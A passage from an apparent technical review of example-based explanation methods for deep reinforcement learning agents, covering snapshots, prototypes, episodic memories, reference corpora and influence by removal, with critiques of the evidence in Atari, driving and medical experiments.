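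No snapshot in this example records the agent going right. The regression gives right a value near zero because it has almost no relevant data, not because the agent tried going right and did badly. If the Q-values for left had been negative, right would have had the higher value for the same reason.

The choice of action vectors matters more in games with more actions. MsPacman has nine, including standing still and four diagonal moves, but Dao and colleagues give vectors only for the four actions in the maze. If standing still is the zero vector, its similarity to each straight move is 0.37. A bad experience of standing still would then count more heavily against going left than a bad experience of going up would.

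These sums describe only the surrogate, so the network's own Q-values should confirm the order of the two actions.

### The maze

The 2018 experiments started with a maze of 8 by 8 blocks, which the agent saw as a colour image. The agent lost 1 point for each move and 5 for bumping into an obstacle or the edge. Reaching the goal earned 30 points and ended the run. In training, the agent always started at the top left.

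Early and midway through training, some of the active snapshots had negative weights, but by the end all the active ones had positive weights. Dao and colleagues attribute the change to the replay buffer, which by then held mostly successful moves. A simpler explanation, based on the reward scheme, is that the signs of the weights may just follow the signs of the Q-values. With their discount factor of 0.99, the last move into the goal is worth 30, a good move that starts ten moves away is worth about 19, and one that starts twenty moves away is worth about 7. Even bumping into a wall twenty moves from the goal is worth about 2, because the agent can go on to reach the goal. An agent that has learned the maze therefore has positive Q-values nearly everywhere, while one that is still wandering around has many negative ones.

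The same arithmetic explains why weights grew as the path approached the goal. Snapshots on the right side of the maze had low weights, which Dao and colleagues plausibly attribute to a lack of exploration. In this maze, a state close to a snapshot with a low Q-value may only be far from the goal, though Dao suggests in the dissertation that such a state is dangerous.

Dao and colleagues then ran the trained agent from a familiar starting point and an unfamiliar one. The agent took the shortest route from the familiar point, and they report that the snapshots had captured the right decision at each junction. It took a longer route when it started from the unfamiliar point, and they say the retrieved snapshots show where it went wrong.

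Moving the start is a real intervention, and it shows that the agent does worse where it has less experience. It does not show whether the snapshots explain the wrong turns. A similarity ranking always returns three snapshots, however poor the match. If the best match had been clearly worse at the wrong turns than at the right ones, the similarities could have served as a warning. The figure prints a similarity above each snapshot, but the paper does not compare these values between the two routes, and two routes would be too few to establish a pattern.

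### Pong

In Pong, the agent moves a paddle to return a ball. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it misses the ball. At the end of training, the storage held 764 snapshots, 221 of them active.

Dao and colleagues looked at the three snapshots with the largest weights at three stages of training. After 300,000 iterations, these snapshots showed moments just before the agent lost a point. At 1.5 million, they showed the agent returning the ball, but only when the ball was already close. At 1.9 million, as training converged, they included a harmful action to avoid and good moves made while the ball was still far away.

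This account of learning to play Pong is sensible and fits the reward curve, but it rests on nine images. Q-learning would also tend to produce the same sequence in any agent that improves, because rewards reach earlier states only through repeated updates, as in the staircase example. At first, only states right before a point have values far from zero, so there is little else for the regression to describe.

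In one decision the paper shows, the agent hits the ball with the edge of its paddle to beat the opponent, a shot it used repeatedly. The three most similar snapshots all showed that shot. Dao and colleagues take this as a sign of a strongly preferred action. It suggests that the agent had often been in this situation, but a viewer learns little more from three near-copies than from one. Ranking by similarity does not penalize repetition, and the storage merges snapshots only when their similarity is above 0.99.

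A person looking at these images will probably watch the ball, but the agent may not. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduces modified versions of Atari games, cites evidence that agents trained on Pong rely heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that highlighting what matters to such agents marks the ball and both paddles, and argues that only changing the game can expose the shortcut. Neither paper examined Dao and colleagues' agent, but a stored Pong frame also contains the ball and both paddles, so retrieving it does not show which of them the network used.

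### MsPacman and the food near the ghosts

In MsPacman, the agent eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. This run ended with 993 snapshots, 236 of them active. After 300,000 iterations, the top three snapshots by weight mostly showed the agent standing still, which Dao and colleagues interpret as the agent learning that it has to keep moving. At 1.2 million iterations, the top three were about food. At 2.4 million, one had a negative weight and seemed to show the agent avoiding a ghost, while the other two had positive weights and showed it heading for food with a ghost nearby.

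From those last two images, Dao and colleagues concluded that the agent gives too much weight to food and too little to staying alive. They called this "the key reason" that Double DQN falls short of human play in the game. They suggested that an imbalance between positive and negative rewards in the replay buffer might be the cause.

*Evidence-based Debugging with DRL-Monitor* (Dao and Lee, 2019) uses the same case to present the recorder as a debugger, comparing it to the print statements that programmers use to see what a program is doing. The monitor records evidence while the agent trains, a person looks through it for bad behaviour, and the developer then changes the training to correct that behaviour. An advantage over methods that examine only the final network is that people can inspect the agent before training has finished. But Dao and Lee only named the bias and did not try to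 fix it, and in ordinary debugging the fix confirms that the programmer has found the bug.

Two images are weak evidence, and the way they were selected makes them weaker. States with high Q-values tend to get large positive weights, and in this game a high Q-value usually means there is food to eat. The maze has four ghosts, so some of those states will have a ghost nearby. Dao and colleagues do not report how often the agent went for food near a ghost, how often it died as a result, or whether it had a safer move.

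Heading towards a ghost can be a good move, because ghosts turn blue after a power pellet and can be eaten for a short time. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the points as 10 for a pellet, 50 for a power pellet, and 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 for the ghosts. Dao and colleagues do not say whether the ghosts in their two images were edible.

The suggested cause may also be wrong. In the game as described, eating a dot earns 10 points and losing a life deducts none, so the buffer can't contain negative rewards. Losing a life only limits the points the agent can still collect. An agent that takes risks for food might be estimating its rewards correctly, in which case the problem is the rewards themselves.

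One could test whether the agent overvalues the food by restoring the game to the pictured state and playing from there many times with each possible action. If the move towards the food earns less reward than its Q-value predicts, and another move earns more, the agent overvalues the food. If the Q-value is accurate and no other move does better, the human observer wants something that the reward doesn't measure.

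### Other explanations for the same score

*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) links poor play in this game to reward clipping, the common practice of limiting every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping makes a ghost worth 1,600 points count the same as a pellet, and a Double DQN agent trained this way valued ghosts no more than pellets. When van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clipping and rescaled the learning targets instead, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. On this account, the agent puts too little value on eating ghosts, whereas Dao and colleagues think it does too little to avoid them. Both explanations could be true, but van Hasselt and colleagues supported theirs with an experiment. Dao and colleagues do not say whether they clipped rewards, so it is unclear whether clipping affected their 2018 agent.

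The agent might also be following a memorized route. *HackAtari* reports that scores in MsPacman drop when the walls are moved, and attributes this to agents memorizing a pattern instead of learning to navigate. Memorizing is easy because the usual Atari software is deterministic and, as *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* points out, MsPacman effectively always starts the same way. An agent repeating a route would pass food and ghosts without necessarily responding to either.

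Researchers had run into the same difficulty with saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which parts of an image affect a network's output. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on such maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each claim into a statement about what the agent has learned and how it behaves as a result, then testing it by changing the game itself.

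They did this for Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. Enemies close to the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and inconsistent, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect. The agent did play worse when they replaced the displayed score with random numbers, though few people looking at a snapshot would guess that the agent depended on the score.

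One could test the MsPacman diagnosis in a similar way, by removing the food near the ghost in one version of the two pictured states and moving the ghost far away in another. If the food draws the agent in, the agent should turn away from the ghost once the food is gone, whereas an agent following a remembered route should carry on in both versions. To show that this behaviour is the key reason for the low score, a developer would also have to train the agent out of it and measure how much the gap to human players narrows.

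### A version with fewer snapshots

Dao, Huff and Lee (2021), in *Learning Sparse Evidence-Driven Interpretation to Understand Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to make the collection of snapshots small enough to read. Their regression fits *state values*, which estimate the future reward from a state under the current policy rather than the value of each action. It therefore doesn't need separate snapshots for different actions in similar states.

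They also hide parts of each image before comparing it with others. The method works out how strongly the probability of the chosen action depends on each part of the image, averages the result over slightly noisy copies, scales it to between 0 and 1, and blanks out everything below a threshold. At a threshold of 0, the whole image stays visible. Dao gives the results in the dissertation:

| Threshold | Breakout: snapshots | Breakout: error | Pong: snapshots |
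|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 414 | 0.0 | 357 |
| 0.2 | 152 | 1.30 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 128 | 1.39 | 82 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 1.56 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 124 | 1.82 | 78 |

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the regression's state values and the network's. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, each hit on the bricks earns one point, so an error of 1.82 equals the points from nearly two hits. Dao does not give the spread of the state values, so it is hard to judge how bad that is. Nearly all of the reduction comes with the first step, from no masking to a threshold of 0.2. After that, the counts go up and down while the Breakout error keeps rising, so there is little reason to use the higher thresholds.

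Dao compares the new Pong counts with the 764 snapshots from 2018 and attributes part of the drop to using state values. But the new version also used PPO instead of Double DQN for training, and a linear kernel, which multiplies two latent representations entry by entry and sums the results. Any of these changes could have lowered the count.

The linear kernel also explains the perfect fit at a threshold of 0. In this network, the state value is a linear function of the latent representation $z$, and so is a weighted sum of linear kernels, $\sum_i w_i\,z_i^\top z$. Any snapshots whose latent representations span the latent space can therefore reproduce the network's values exactly, up to a constant, even if the agent learned nothing from them. So an error of zero isn't evidence that the method has found important moments. Masking breaks this match if the regression is still fitted to the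 values of the unmasked images, as the rising error suggests.

Using fewer snapshots also weakens the explanation. Without an action kernel, the regression can show which stored states make the current state look valuable, but not why the agent went left instead of right. The action affects only which pixels stay visible. And a linear kernel is not capped at 1, so a snapshot can get a high similarity score just because its latent representation has large entries.

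The masks also raise a problem that Atrey and colleagues describe for saliency methods in general. The game could not produce an image with parts blanked out, so a network's response to one may be poor evidence of how it behaves in normal play.

Dao supports the method with a few Breakout images. When the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the regression kept snapshots of a shot at one of the last bricks, a save, and a trick shot that earned a long run of points. It dropped three that Dao considers similar to snapshots still in the set. These examples are reasonable, but Dao picked them by hand and did not test whether people understand the agent better with 124 images than with 414.

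### Training on the snapshots

If the regression finds the experiences that matter, replaying them more often might help an agent learn. Dao and Lee tested this in *Relevant Experiences in Replay Buffer* with a method called Relevant Experience Replay. Every 256 steps, the training program fits the regression to the latest 256 records and tags those the regression keeps. Each training batch of 64 then contains 32 tagged records and 32 untagged ones. If a tenth of the records in the buffer are tagged, a tagged record is nine times as likely as an untagged one to enter a batch.

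The experiments compared the method with uniform sampling and with prioritised replay, which favours records with large errors. They covered 11 Atari games, with 12 million steps per run and a small buffer of 10,000 records. The reported average gain over uniform sampling was 47%. No gain was possible in Pong and Freeway, since the agent reached the best possible result anyway, and the improvement was slight in Double Dunk and Fishing Derby.

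Dao and Lee ran each method only once in most of the games. Because of limited computing resources, they ran each method five times only in Boxing and Enduro, and found significant differences in both (p-values of 0.00008 and 0.0012). Those two games are the strongest evidence that the method helps.

The 47% itself is hard to interpret because of how they calculated it. For each game they used

$$\frac{\text{score with tags} - \text{human score}}{\text{score without tags} - \text{human score}}$$

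This works if both agents play better than the human. If both play worse, the ratio falls as the agent with tags improves. Suppose the human scores 100 and the agent without tags scores 50. An agent with tags that scores 75 gets a ratio of 0.5, and one that scores 20 gets 1.6. Dao and Lee describe a correction for scores below the human level, but only for the comparison between uniform and prioritised replay. The ratio is also very sensitive when the agent without tags scores close to the human. If the human scores 100, the agent without tags 101 and the agent with tags 102, the one-point difference between the agents counts as a 100% gain.

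Beating prioritised replay is not a demanding test, either. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) found that no prioritised variant consistently outperformed uniform sampling in control tasks, and noted that follow-up studies of the original gains in Atari had mixed results. Later studies of a new sampling scheme that does well in one run per game may have mixed results too.

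Even if the gain is real, it doesn't show that the snapshots explain the agent's actions. A record can be worth replaying because the agent has not yet learned from it, which means it hasn't influenced what the agent currently does. Replaying a record that did shape the current policy may be useless, because its error has fallen to zero. The experiment also doesn't use any of the rankings. A tag marks a record that the regression kept when describing a batch of 256, and is unrelated to any particular decision.

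The tagged records could also help the agent just by making each batch more varied, regardless of their importance. The regression drops near-duplicates, and consecutive frames of an Atari game are often almost identical, so the tagged half of each batch is probably more varied than the rest.

Two more comparisons would help separate these possibilities. In one, the program would tag the same number of records at random and still fill half of each batch with them. A similar gain would mean that replaying almost any small subset more often is enough. In the other, it would tag the same number of records, chosen to be far apart in the latent space regardless of their Q-values. If the regression's tags led to better results than both alternatives, over several runs per game, then the tagged records would have some value for training beyond their variety. Testing whether the tagged records caused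 a particular action would require removing them and training the agent again.

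## Comparing the current state with prototypes, memories or a reference corpus

The network that DRL-Monitor watches does not use the snapshots when it acts. In some other systems that explain an action by comparing the current state with stored examples, the comparison helps produce the action. In others, it only imitates an already trained agent, so researchers have to measure how closely it matches that agent.

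### Prototypes fitted to a finished agent

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) imitates a game-playing agent and explains its actions with typical states, called *prototypes*. Its input is 30,000 states from the trained agent's games, each paired with the action the agent chose. It does not use the agent's network, its Q-values or the game itself.

In Super Mario Bros., a pipe and a hole look different, but Mario has to jump over both. Ragodos and colleagues call this *scenario similarity*, as opposed to *visual similarity*. ProtoX uses both kinds to match states, because users might not see why two pictures belong together if it used only scenario similarity, and visual similarity alone would group the frame just before a jump with the frame in which the jump begins.

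ProtoX first trains an encoder, a network that turns a state into a latent representation, by *contrastive learning*. This kind of training pulls the representations of some pairs together and pushes those of others apart. For each state $s$, the program picks a state $s^+$ that is close in time and has the same action, a state $s^-$ that is close in time but has a different action, and a state $s^{--}$ from much earlier or later. With $f$ as the encoder, the loss is

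$$\max\big(\|f(s)-f(s^+)\|^2-\|f(s)-f(s^-)\|^2+m_1,\,0\big)+\max\big(\|f(s)-f(s^+)\|^2-\|f(s^-)-f(s^{--})\|^2+m_2,\,0\big)$$

The first term is zero once the squared distance between $s$ and $s^+$ is smaller than that between $s$ and $s^-$ by at least the margin $m_1$. The second term is zero once the squared distance between $s$ and $s^+$ is smaller than that between $s^-$ and $s^{--}$ by at least $m_2$. Since the choice of pairs depends on the agent's actions, even the "visual" similarity partly reflects similar behaviour.

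The program then freezes the encoder and trains a linear layer $A$ on top of it to capture scenario similarity. A penalty on $\|A^\top A-I\|^2$ keeps this layer close to one that preserves all distances. In an example from Ragodos and colleagues, jumps over a pipe appear among the states most similar to a jump over a hole only after this layer is applied. A layer that preserved distances exactly could not bring the two kinds of jump any closer together, so the scenario similarity comes entirely from how much $A$ changes the distances.

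For each action $a$, ProtoX adds up the evidence from all prototypes $p_j$ and predicts the action with the highest total:

$$e^a(s)=\sum_j w_j^a\,\exp\big(-\beta\,\|A f(s)-p_j\|\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.05$. This is a weight times a similarity, as with snapshots, except that each prototype has a separate weight for every action. One prototype can therefore count in favour of jumping and against running. During training a prototype is just a vector, and every 25 passes through the data the program replaces it with the representation of the nearest real state, which gives users a picture to look at. Many prototypes end up on the same state, and the program merges them. In one Mario level, 350 became 17.

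### How well ProtoX matches the agent

Ragodos and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of test states in which ProtoX predicts the agent's action. They also measured it at *flip points*, where the agent's action differs from its previous one. For comparison, they trained an ordinary image network without prototypes on the same data.

| Game | ProtoX, all states | ProtoX, flip points | Ordinary network, all states | Ordinary network, flip points |
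|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 84% | 95% | 80% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 93% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 95% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

Using prototypes lowers fidelity by about three percentage points on average. Flip points, where the agent changes its action, matter more for explanation because people are likely to ask about those changes. In Seaquest, ProtoX is wrong in 4% of all states but in 13% of flip points, compared with 1% of flip points for the ordinary network.

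An action can be predicted correctly for the wrong reason. Ragodos and colleagues trained a bad Mario agent that never jumps and always dies by running into the first enemy. Their method, ProtoX, matched the moment before death to a state at the start of the level, where nothing is in the way. When they covered parts of that prototype, they found that the match depended mainly on the sky, and they concluded that the agent was looking only at the sky.

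The test doesn't support that conclusion, because the encoder belongs to ProtoX and not to the agent. An agent that never jumps is easy to imitate without using information about enemies, so ProtoX may have used the sky because imitating the agent didn't require anything else. Changing the sky in the game and checking whether the agent behaves differently would test the claim directly.

Some prototypes are also hard to read. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent learned to fire at enemies before they came into view, so ProtoX has prototypes that show the submarine firing with no visible target. Ragodos and colleagues did not test whether people understand the explanations, and a study with image classifiers gives some reason to doubt that they do. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw one image per prototype scored 51.5%, indistinguishable from guessing. With several images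 per prototype, they scored 62.1%. Ragodos and colleagues also use many states to interpret a prototype, overlaying the 60 most similar to it.

### An agent that acts from its prototypes

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) makes the prototypes part of the agent. Its Prototype-Wrapper Network, or PW-Net, keeps a trained agent's encoder but replaces the final layer with a comparison to prototypes that people choose. For a driving agent, someone might choose a picture of a right-hand bend to stand for steering right.

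Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the calculation. Let $z$ be the latent representation of the current state. For prototype $j$ of action $i$, a small linear layer $h_{i,j}$ turns $z$ into $z_{i,j}$. The network then takes the squared distance $D_{i,j}$ between $z_{i,j}$ and the prototype's vector, and converts it into a similarity that grows as the distance shrinks:

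$$\mathrm{sim}_{i,j}=\log\frac{D_{i,j}+1}{D_{i,j}+\varepsilon},\qquad a'_i=\sum_j W'_{i,j}\,\mathrm{sim}_{i,j}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the match is exact. People also set the weights $W'$, so training adjusts only the layers $h_{i,j}$, to make the output $a'$ imitate the original agent.

Suppose the steering output has two prototypes, a right-hand bend with weight 1 and a left-hand bend with weight −1. The current state is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the right-hand bend and 4 from the left-hand one. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore, the similarities are $\log(1.5/0.5)=1.10$ and $\log(5/4)=0.22$. The output is $1.10-0.22=0.88$, so the car steers right. Without the right-hand prototype, the output would be −0.22 and the car would steer slightly left.

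PW-Net is a new agent, however, and does not always act as the original would. When Borzillo and colleagues ran both in a car-racing game, the rewards were almost the same (218.57 for PW-Net and 218.41 for the original). In Pong, PW-Net earned 10.72 against the original's 11.94 and chose the same action 88.93% of the time. The prototypes are part of every decision PW-Net makes, but they give a wrong account of the original Pong agent about one time in nine. Anyone who wants built-in examples therefore has to use PW-Net in place of the original.

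Later versions avoid the effort of choosing prototypes by hand. Borzillo and colleagues let the network learn a pool of prototypes that different actions can share. Their version scored 13.03 in Pong and matched the original agent 88.08% of the time, so its higher score did not come from closer imitation.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) describes a method that selects the prototypes before training the wrapper. Vamshi and Yang run the finished agent and record its latent representations, then train a small network to group states by action while preserving the local shape of the data. The network learns one typical vector per action, and the recorded state nearest to that vector becomes the action's prototype. In six environments, the resulting agents scored about as high as the originals or higher. The largest difference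 was in Pong, where the resulting agent scored 14.96 and the original scored 12.07.

The method needs a single action label for each state, which is awkward when an agent sets several continuous controls at once. Vamshi and Yang label such a state with the control that has the largest absolute value. For a walking robot, this gives bending a joint hard and straightening it hard the same label, and a single prototype has to represent both.

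### What people learned from the prototypes

Kenny and colleagues report that people in a user study performed better at the task with PW-Net than with standard explanation methods or no explanation. Their trust also matched the agent's reliability more closely.

Vamshi and Yang ran a study with their automatic prototypes and the car-racing agent. One group of 25 people saw the prototypes. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Each person rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of 20 situations. Ten were from the normal game, where the car drove safely, and ten were from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles, where it failed.

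Both groups gave similar ratings in the normal game. In the modified game, the people who had seen prototypes gave lower, more accurate ratings, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety. Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They slightly preferred those chosen by people, except for acceleration, where the two kinds did equally well.

This is useful evidence that prototypes can help people anticipate failures, but it doesn't show that people understood individual decisions. The prototypes described the agent in general, without weights for the situation at hand. Participants may just have noticed that none of the pictures contained a red obstacle. They might have anticipated the same failure from a few randomly chosen training frames, and comparing the prototypes with such frames would show whether the selection matters.

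### Memories of states that the network misjudges

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, took their examples from an agent that estimates value in two ways. Its design, Complementary Temporal Difference Learning, is inspired by the brain, where the neocortex learns slowly and generalizes while the hippocampus quickly stores individual events. The agent uses a deep network as the counterpart of the neocortex and a small memory as the counterpart of the hippocampus, with a state and a value stored in each memory slot.

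The larger the network's error in a state, the more strongly the memory adjusts its slots towards that state. The memory thus fills up with states that the network values badly, such as two neighbouring squares with very different rewards. The agent finds the stored state $m$ closest to the current state $s$ and combines the two estimates:

$$\beta=e^{-\|s-m\|},\qquad V(s)=\beta\,V_{\text{memory}}(m)+(1-\beta)\,V_{\text{network}}(s)$$

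To produce an explanation, Blakeman and Mareschal let the trained agent complete the task once more without learning. At each step, they record the memory the agent used, that memory's $\beta$ and the action the agent took. If a memory appears more than once, they keep the entry with the highest $\beta$, and they drop every entry with a $\beta$ below 0.5. The result is a short list of states and actions, in the order the agent used them, that explains how it completed the task and leaves out most of the steps.

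Because the action comes from the final run, the list does not show what the agent did when it stored the memory. A slot may also hold a state the agent never visited, since the memory moves its slots gradually towards new states. This does little harm on a grid, but with camera images a slot could become a blend of several pictures.

The cutoff at 0.5 selects memories by their weight $\beta$, not by how much they change the value. If the memory and the network both estimate 6, the combined value is 6 whatever $\beta$ is, but the memory is still listed if it is a close match. If the network estimates 8, the memory estimates −10 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the memory lowers the value from 8 to 2.6, but the cutoff removes it. Ranking memories by $\beta\,(V_{\text{memory}}-V_{\text{network}})$ would avoid this problem.

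The storage rule favours experiences the agent can learn from. The robot's fall on the stairs had an error of −40, so a memory of this kind would probably store it. But the robot chooses at the doorway, 3 metres away, where the fall's $\beta$ would be 0.05, so the fall would not appear in the explanation.

Blakeman and Mareschal tested the lists by giving them to new agents. They trained 12 agents for 1,000 episodes in two grid worlds and took the list from the best one. New agents with this list solved both grids in about 250 episodes, much sooner than agents without it. Lists from earlier in the best agent's training also sped up learning at first, but the new agents that used them usually ended up with lower scores.

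They also gave some agents the same number of memories, chosen at random from the final run. In the grid worlds, these agents did only slightly worse than those given the memories picked by the selection rule. The difference was much larger in a continuous-action version of the car-on-a-hill task, with 50 agents in each group, so the rule does seem to pick out useful memories when the task is harder.

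These results show that the lists are useful for teaching, but not that the memories account for the first agent's choices. There was also no test with people. When the design includes a separately learned policy, as the car task probably required, the memory affects the values that train the policy, but the policy then chooses actions without using the memory.

### A decision as a weighted mix of past cases

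*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Hüyük and colleagues, 2023) presents the Accountable Offline Controller, designed for settings such as hospitals, where an agent has to learn from existing records because trying out actions would be dangerous. The controller uses the whole set of records as a reference corpus, in order to base every decision on identifiable past cases.

A network first learns to predict an outcome, such as the return, from the current observation, the action and the history so far. Its last layer is linear, so the prediction is a linear function $l$ of the latent representation $b$. Each past case $c$ becomes a point $b^c$ in the latent space with a known outcome $v^c$. To make a decision, the controller samples candidate actions, typically 100, and computes $b$ for each. It then looks for the mix of past cases that comes closest to $b$:

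$$r=\min_{w}\Big\|\,b-\sum_c w_c\,b^c\Big\|,\qquad w_c\ge 0,\quad \sum_c w_c=1,\qquad \hat v=\sum_c w_c\,v^c$$

The conditions on the weights make this a *convex* mix, so it can reach only points between the past cases. The distance left over, $r$, is the *residual*. The controller discards candidates with large residuals and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated outcome $\hat v$. Unlike snapshot weights, which can be negative and stay the same from one decision to the next, these weights are shares of a whole, and the controller recalculates them for each candidate.

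Many different mixes of cases could produce the same point, so Sun and colleagues use the smallest region that contains it. This region has at most $d+1$ cases at its corners if the latent space has $d$ dimensions. They prove that this choice makes the weights unique.

A two-dimensional example needs three cases. Case A lies at (0, 0) with outcome 0, B at (4, 0) with outcome 8, and C at (0, 4) with outcome 4. The linear layer that fits these outcomes is $l(x,y)=2x+y$. The table shows two candidate actions.

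| Candidate's position | Closest mix | Residual | Estimate from the cases | Network's own prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.25 A + 0.25 B + 0.5 C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 2) | 0.75 B + 0.25 C, at (3, 1) | 1.41 | 7 | 10 |

The point (1, 2) lies inside the triangle, so the mix reproduces it exactly. The point (4, 2) lies outside, and the nearest point the mix can reach is (3, 1). If the largest allowed residual is 1, the controller rejects the second candidate despite its higher estimate, because the corpus does not cover it.

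The residual also limits the difference between the last two columns. Sun and colleagues show that this difference is at most $r$ times the norm of $l$, which measures how steeply the prediction can change. Here the norm is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}=2.24$, so the limit is 3.16, and the actual difference is 3. But both columns depend on the learned latent space. If the network maps two very different patients to the same point, the residual between them is zero, but the estimate may still be badly wrong.

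A residual of zero also doesn't guarantee a close precedent. The accepted candidate at (1, 2) is 2.24 from the nearest past case, while the rejected one at (4, 2) is 2 from case B. Choosing the smallest region helps when there are plenty of cases, but someone reviewing the decision should see the individual distances as well as the residual. They should also check which actions the past cases involve, because the action is only one of the inputs to $b$, and the mix of past cases supporting a treatment can include patients who received a different one.

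### What the residual did in practice

Sun and colleagues tested the controller on a pendulum task with data from systems that behave differently. With 100,000 recorded steps, it scored −1.39, where 0 is perfect. The best black-box method, which plans ahead with a learned model, scored −1.5, and copying the most similar case scored −557. A convex mix in a learned space can therefore do far better than plain nearest-neighbour retrieval and still be traced to specific cases.

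They then varied how many candidates the controller kept after ranking them by residual, using 300,000 recorded steps:

| Share of candidates kept | Score |
|---|---|
| 30% | −2.05 |
| 50% | −1.25 |
| 90% | −503.39 |
| 100% | −853.29 |

Without the filter, the controller picks actions that look good only because the corpus contains little data about them. The residual is therefore essential to both the controller's performance and the explanation.

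The filter in this experiment keeps a fixed share of the candidates, so some always pass, even if the corpus covers none of them. A patient unlike anyone in the records would still get a recommendation. To use the residual as a warning, the controller needs an absolute limit on it and a way to hand the decision to a person.

A maze experiment comes closer to testing whether the examples matter. Four experts each recorded 250 runs over different parts of the maze, and the controller had to combine their routes to get from the start to the goal. It could go through an upper gate, as one pair of experts did, or a lower gate, as the other pair did. The cases it combined came from the experts whose route it was following. The controller used an expert's gate more often when Sun and colleagues included more copies of that expert's runs, and less often when they included fewer. It reached the goal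 at a consistently high rate in both conditions.

Sun and colleagues also applied a variant to the records of more than 6,000 hospital patients to predict whether doctors would give oxygen therapy. It was about as accurate as a black-box network. The variant imitates doctors and does not use outcomes, so a mix made up mostly of patients who received oxygen shows that doctors usually gave it in such cases, but not whether it helped. The researchers did not report testing whether clinicians make better decisions when they see the cases.

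### Examples that decide and examples that describe

In PW-Net and the accountable controller, the weights help calculate the action, so the explanation cannot disagree with the agent, whereas ProtoX has to be checked for how often it agrees. Blakeman and Mareschal's method falls in between, because its memories contribute to the value estimate, but so does a network that the list of memories leaves out.

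Built-in weights may accurately show that a decision is 75% case B and 25% case C, but even they don't explain why the neural network placed B close to the current state, which is the hardest part to explain. PW-Net is especially flexible in what it can treat as similar because it learns a separate layer for each prototype. A picture of a left-hand bend can come to match any state in which the original agent steered left, whether because of the bend or because of something in the background.

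High rewards do not rule this out. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up, Vamshi and Yang had no hand-picked prototypes to compare with, so they gave PW-Net the average representation for each action instead. Such an average may not correspond to any posture the humanoid ever took, yet the agent earned a reward of 74,980 with these averages and 75,113 with Vamshi and Yang's own prototypes, a difference well within the standard error of about 800.

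Kenny has since worked on a version that uses named concepts instead of pictures. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, from September 2026, describes the Concept-Wrapper Network, which sits inside a self-driving car's planning system. It translates the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and makes the final part of the planner use them. The team trained it on 130 million labelled scenes, so the concepts have meanings that people fixed in advance. This requires a lot of labelling, and the explanations no longer point to any past case.

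In a road test, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it had detected the cyclist. The concepts showed that the planner had not detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency brake had stopped the car each time. Retrieving similar past situations could easily have reinforced the driver's mistake, since it would have returned more cases of the car stopping near a cyclist.

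None of the weights in these systems measures what the agent learned from an example. ProtoX and Vamshi and Yang's method take their prototypes from states the agent visits after training, so the agent learned nothing from those particular states. If a robot learned to avoid stairs by falling down them, the prototypes would not include the fall, because the trained robot stays away from stairs.

In the accountable controller, a past case appears in the mix and also helped to train the network that decides which cases are close to each other. Deleting the case from the corpus removes it from the mix but doesn't remove its effect on the network. Removing that effect as well would require retraining the network without the case.

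## Removing past experience and learning again

The direct test of support by influence is to remove an experience, train the agent again and compare the new agent with the original. The tester must choose what to remove, which result to compare, and what data the new agent sees after the removal. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that methods usually disagree because they make these choices differently, not because one estimate is more accurate than another.

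### Removing one step from a medical record

Doctors can't safely try out a new treatment policy just to see how well it works. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the policy's value from records of what doctors did under other policies, and a few faulty records can distort the estimate. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, searched for such records by removal. They define the influence of record $j$ as

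$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the policy and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without record $j$.

Repeating the whole estimate for every record would be slow, so they derived exact formulas for several estimators. One estimator values a state and action by averaging over the $n$ records that lie within a fixed distance. Each record contributes a target $y_j$, its reward plus the discounted value of what followed. Removing record $j$ changes the average $\hat q$ by

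$$\frac{\hat q-y_j}{n-1}$$

and a second term accounts for changes that pass back from later states.

Suppose five records have targets of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, which average 2. Removing the last one changes the average by (2 − 10)/4 = −2. With 49 zeros beside the 10, removing it changes the average by only −0.2. A record with many close matches therefore has little influence, because the others make up for its loss. Ranking by similarity ignores this effect, as the near-identical Pong snapshots showed.

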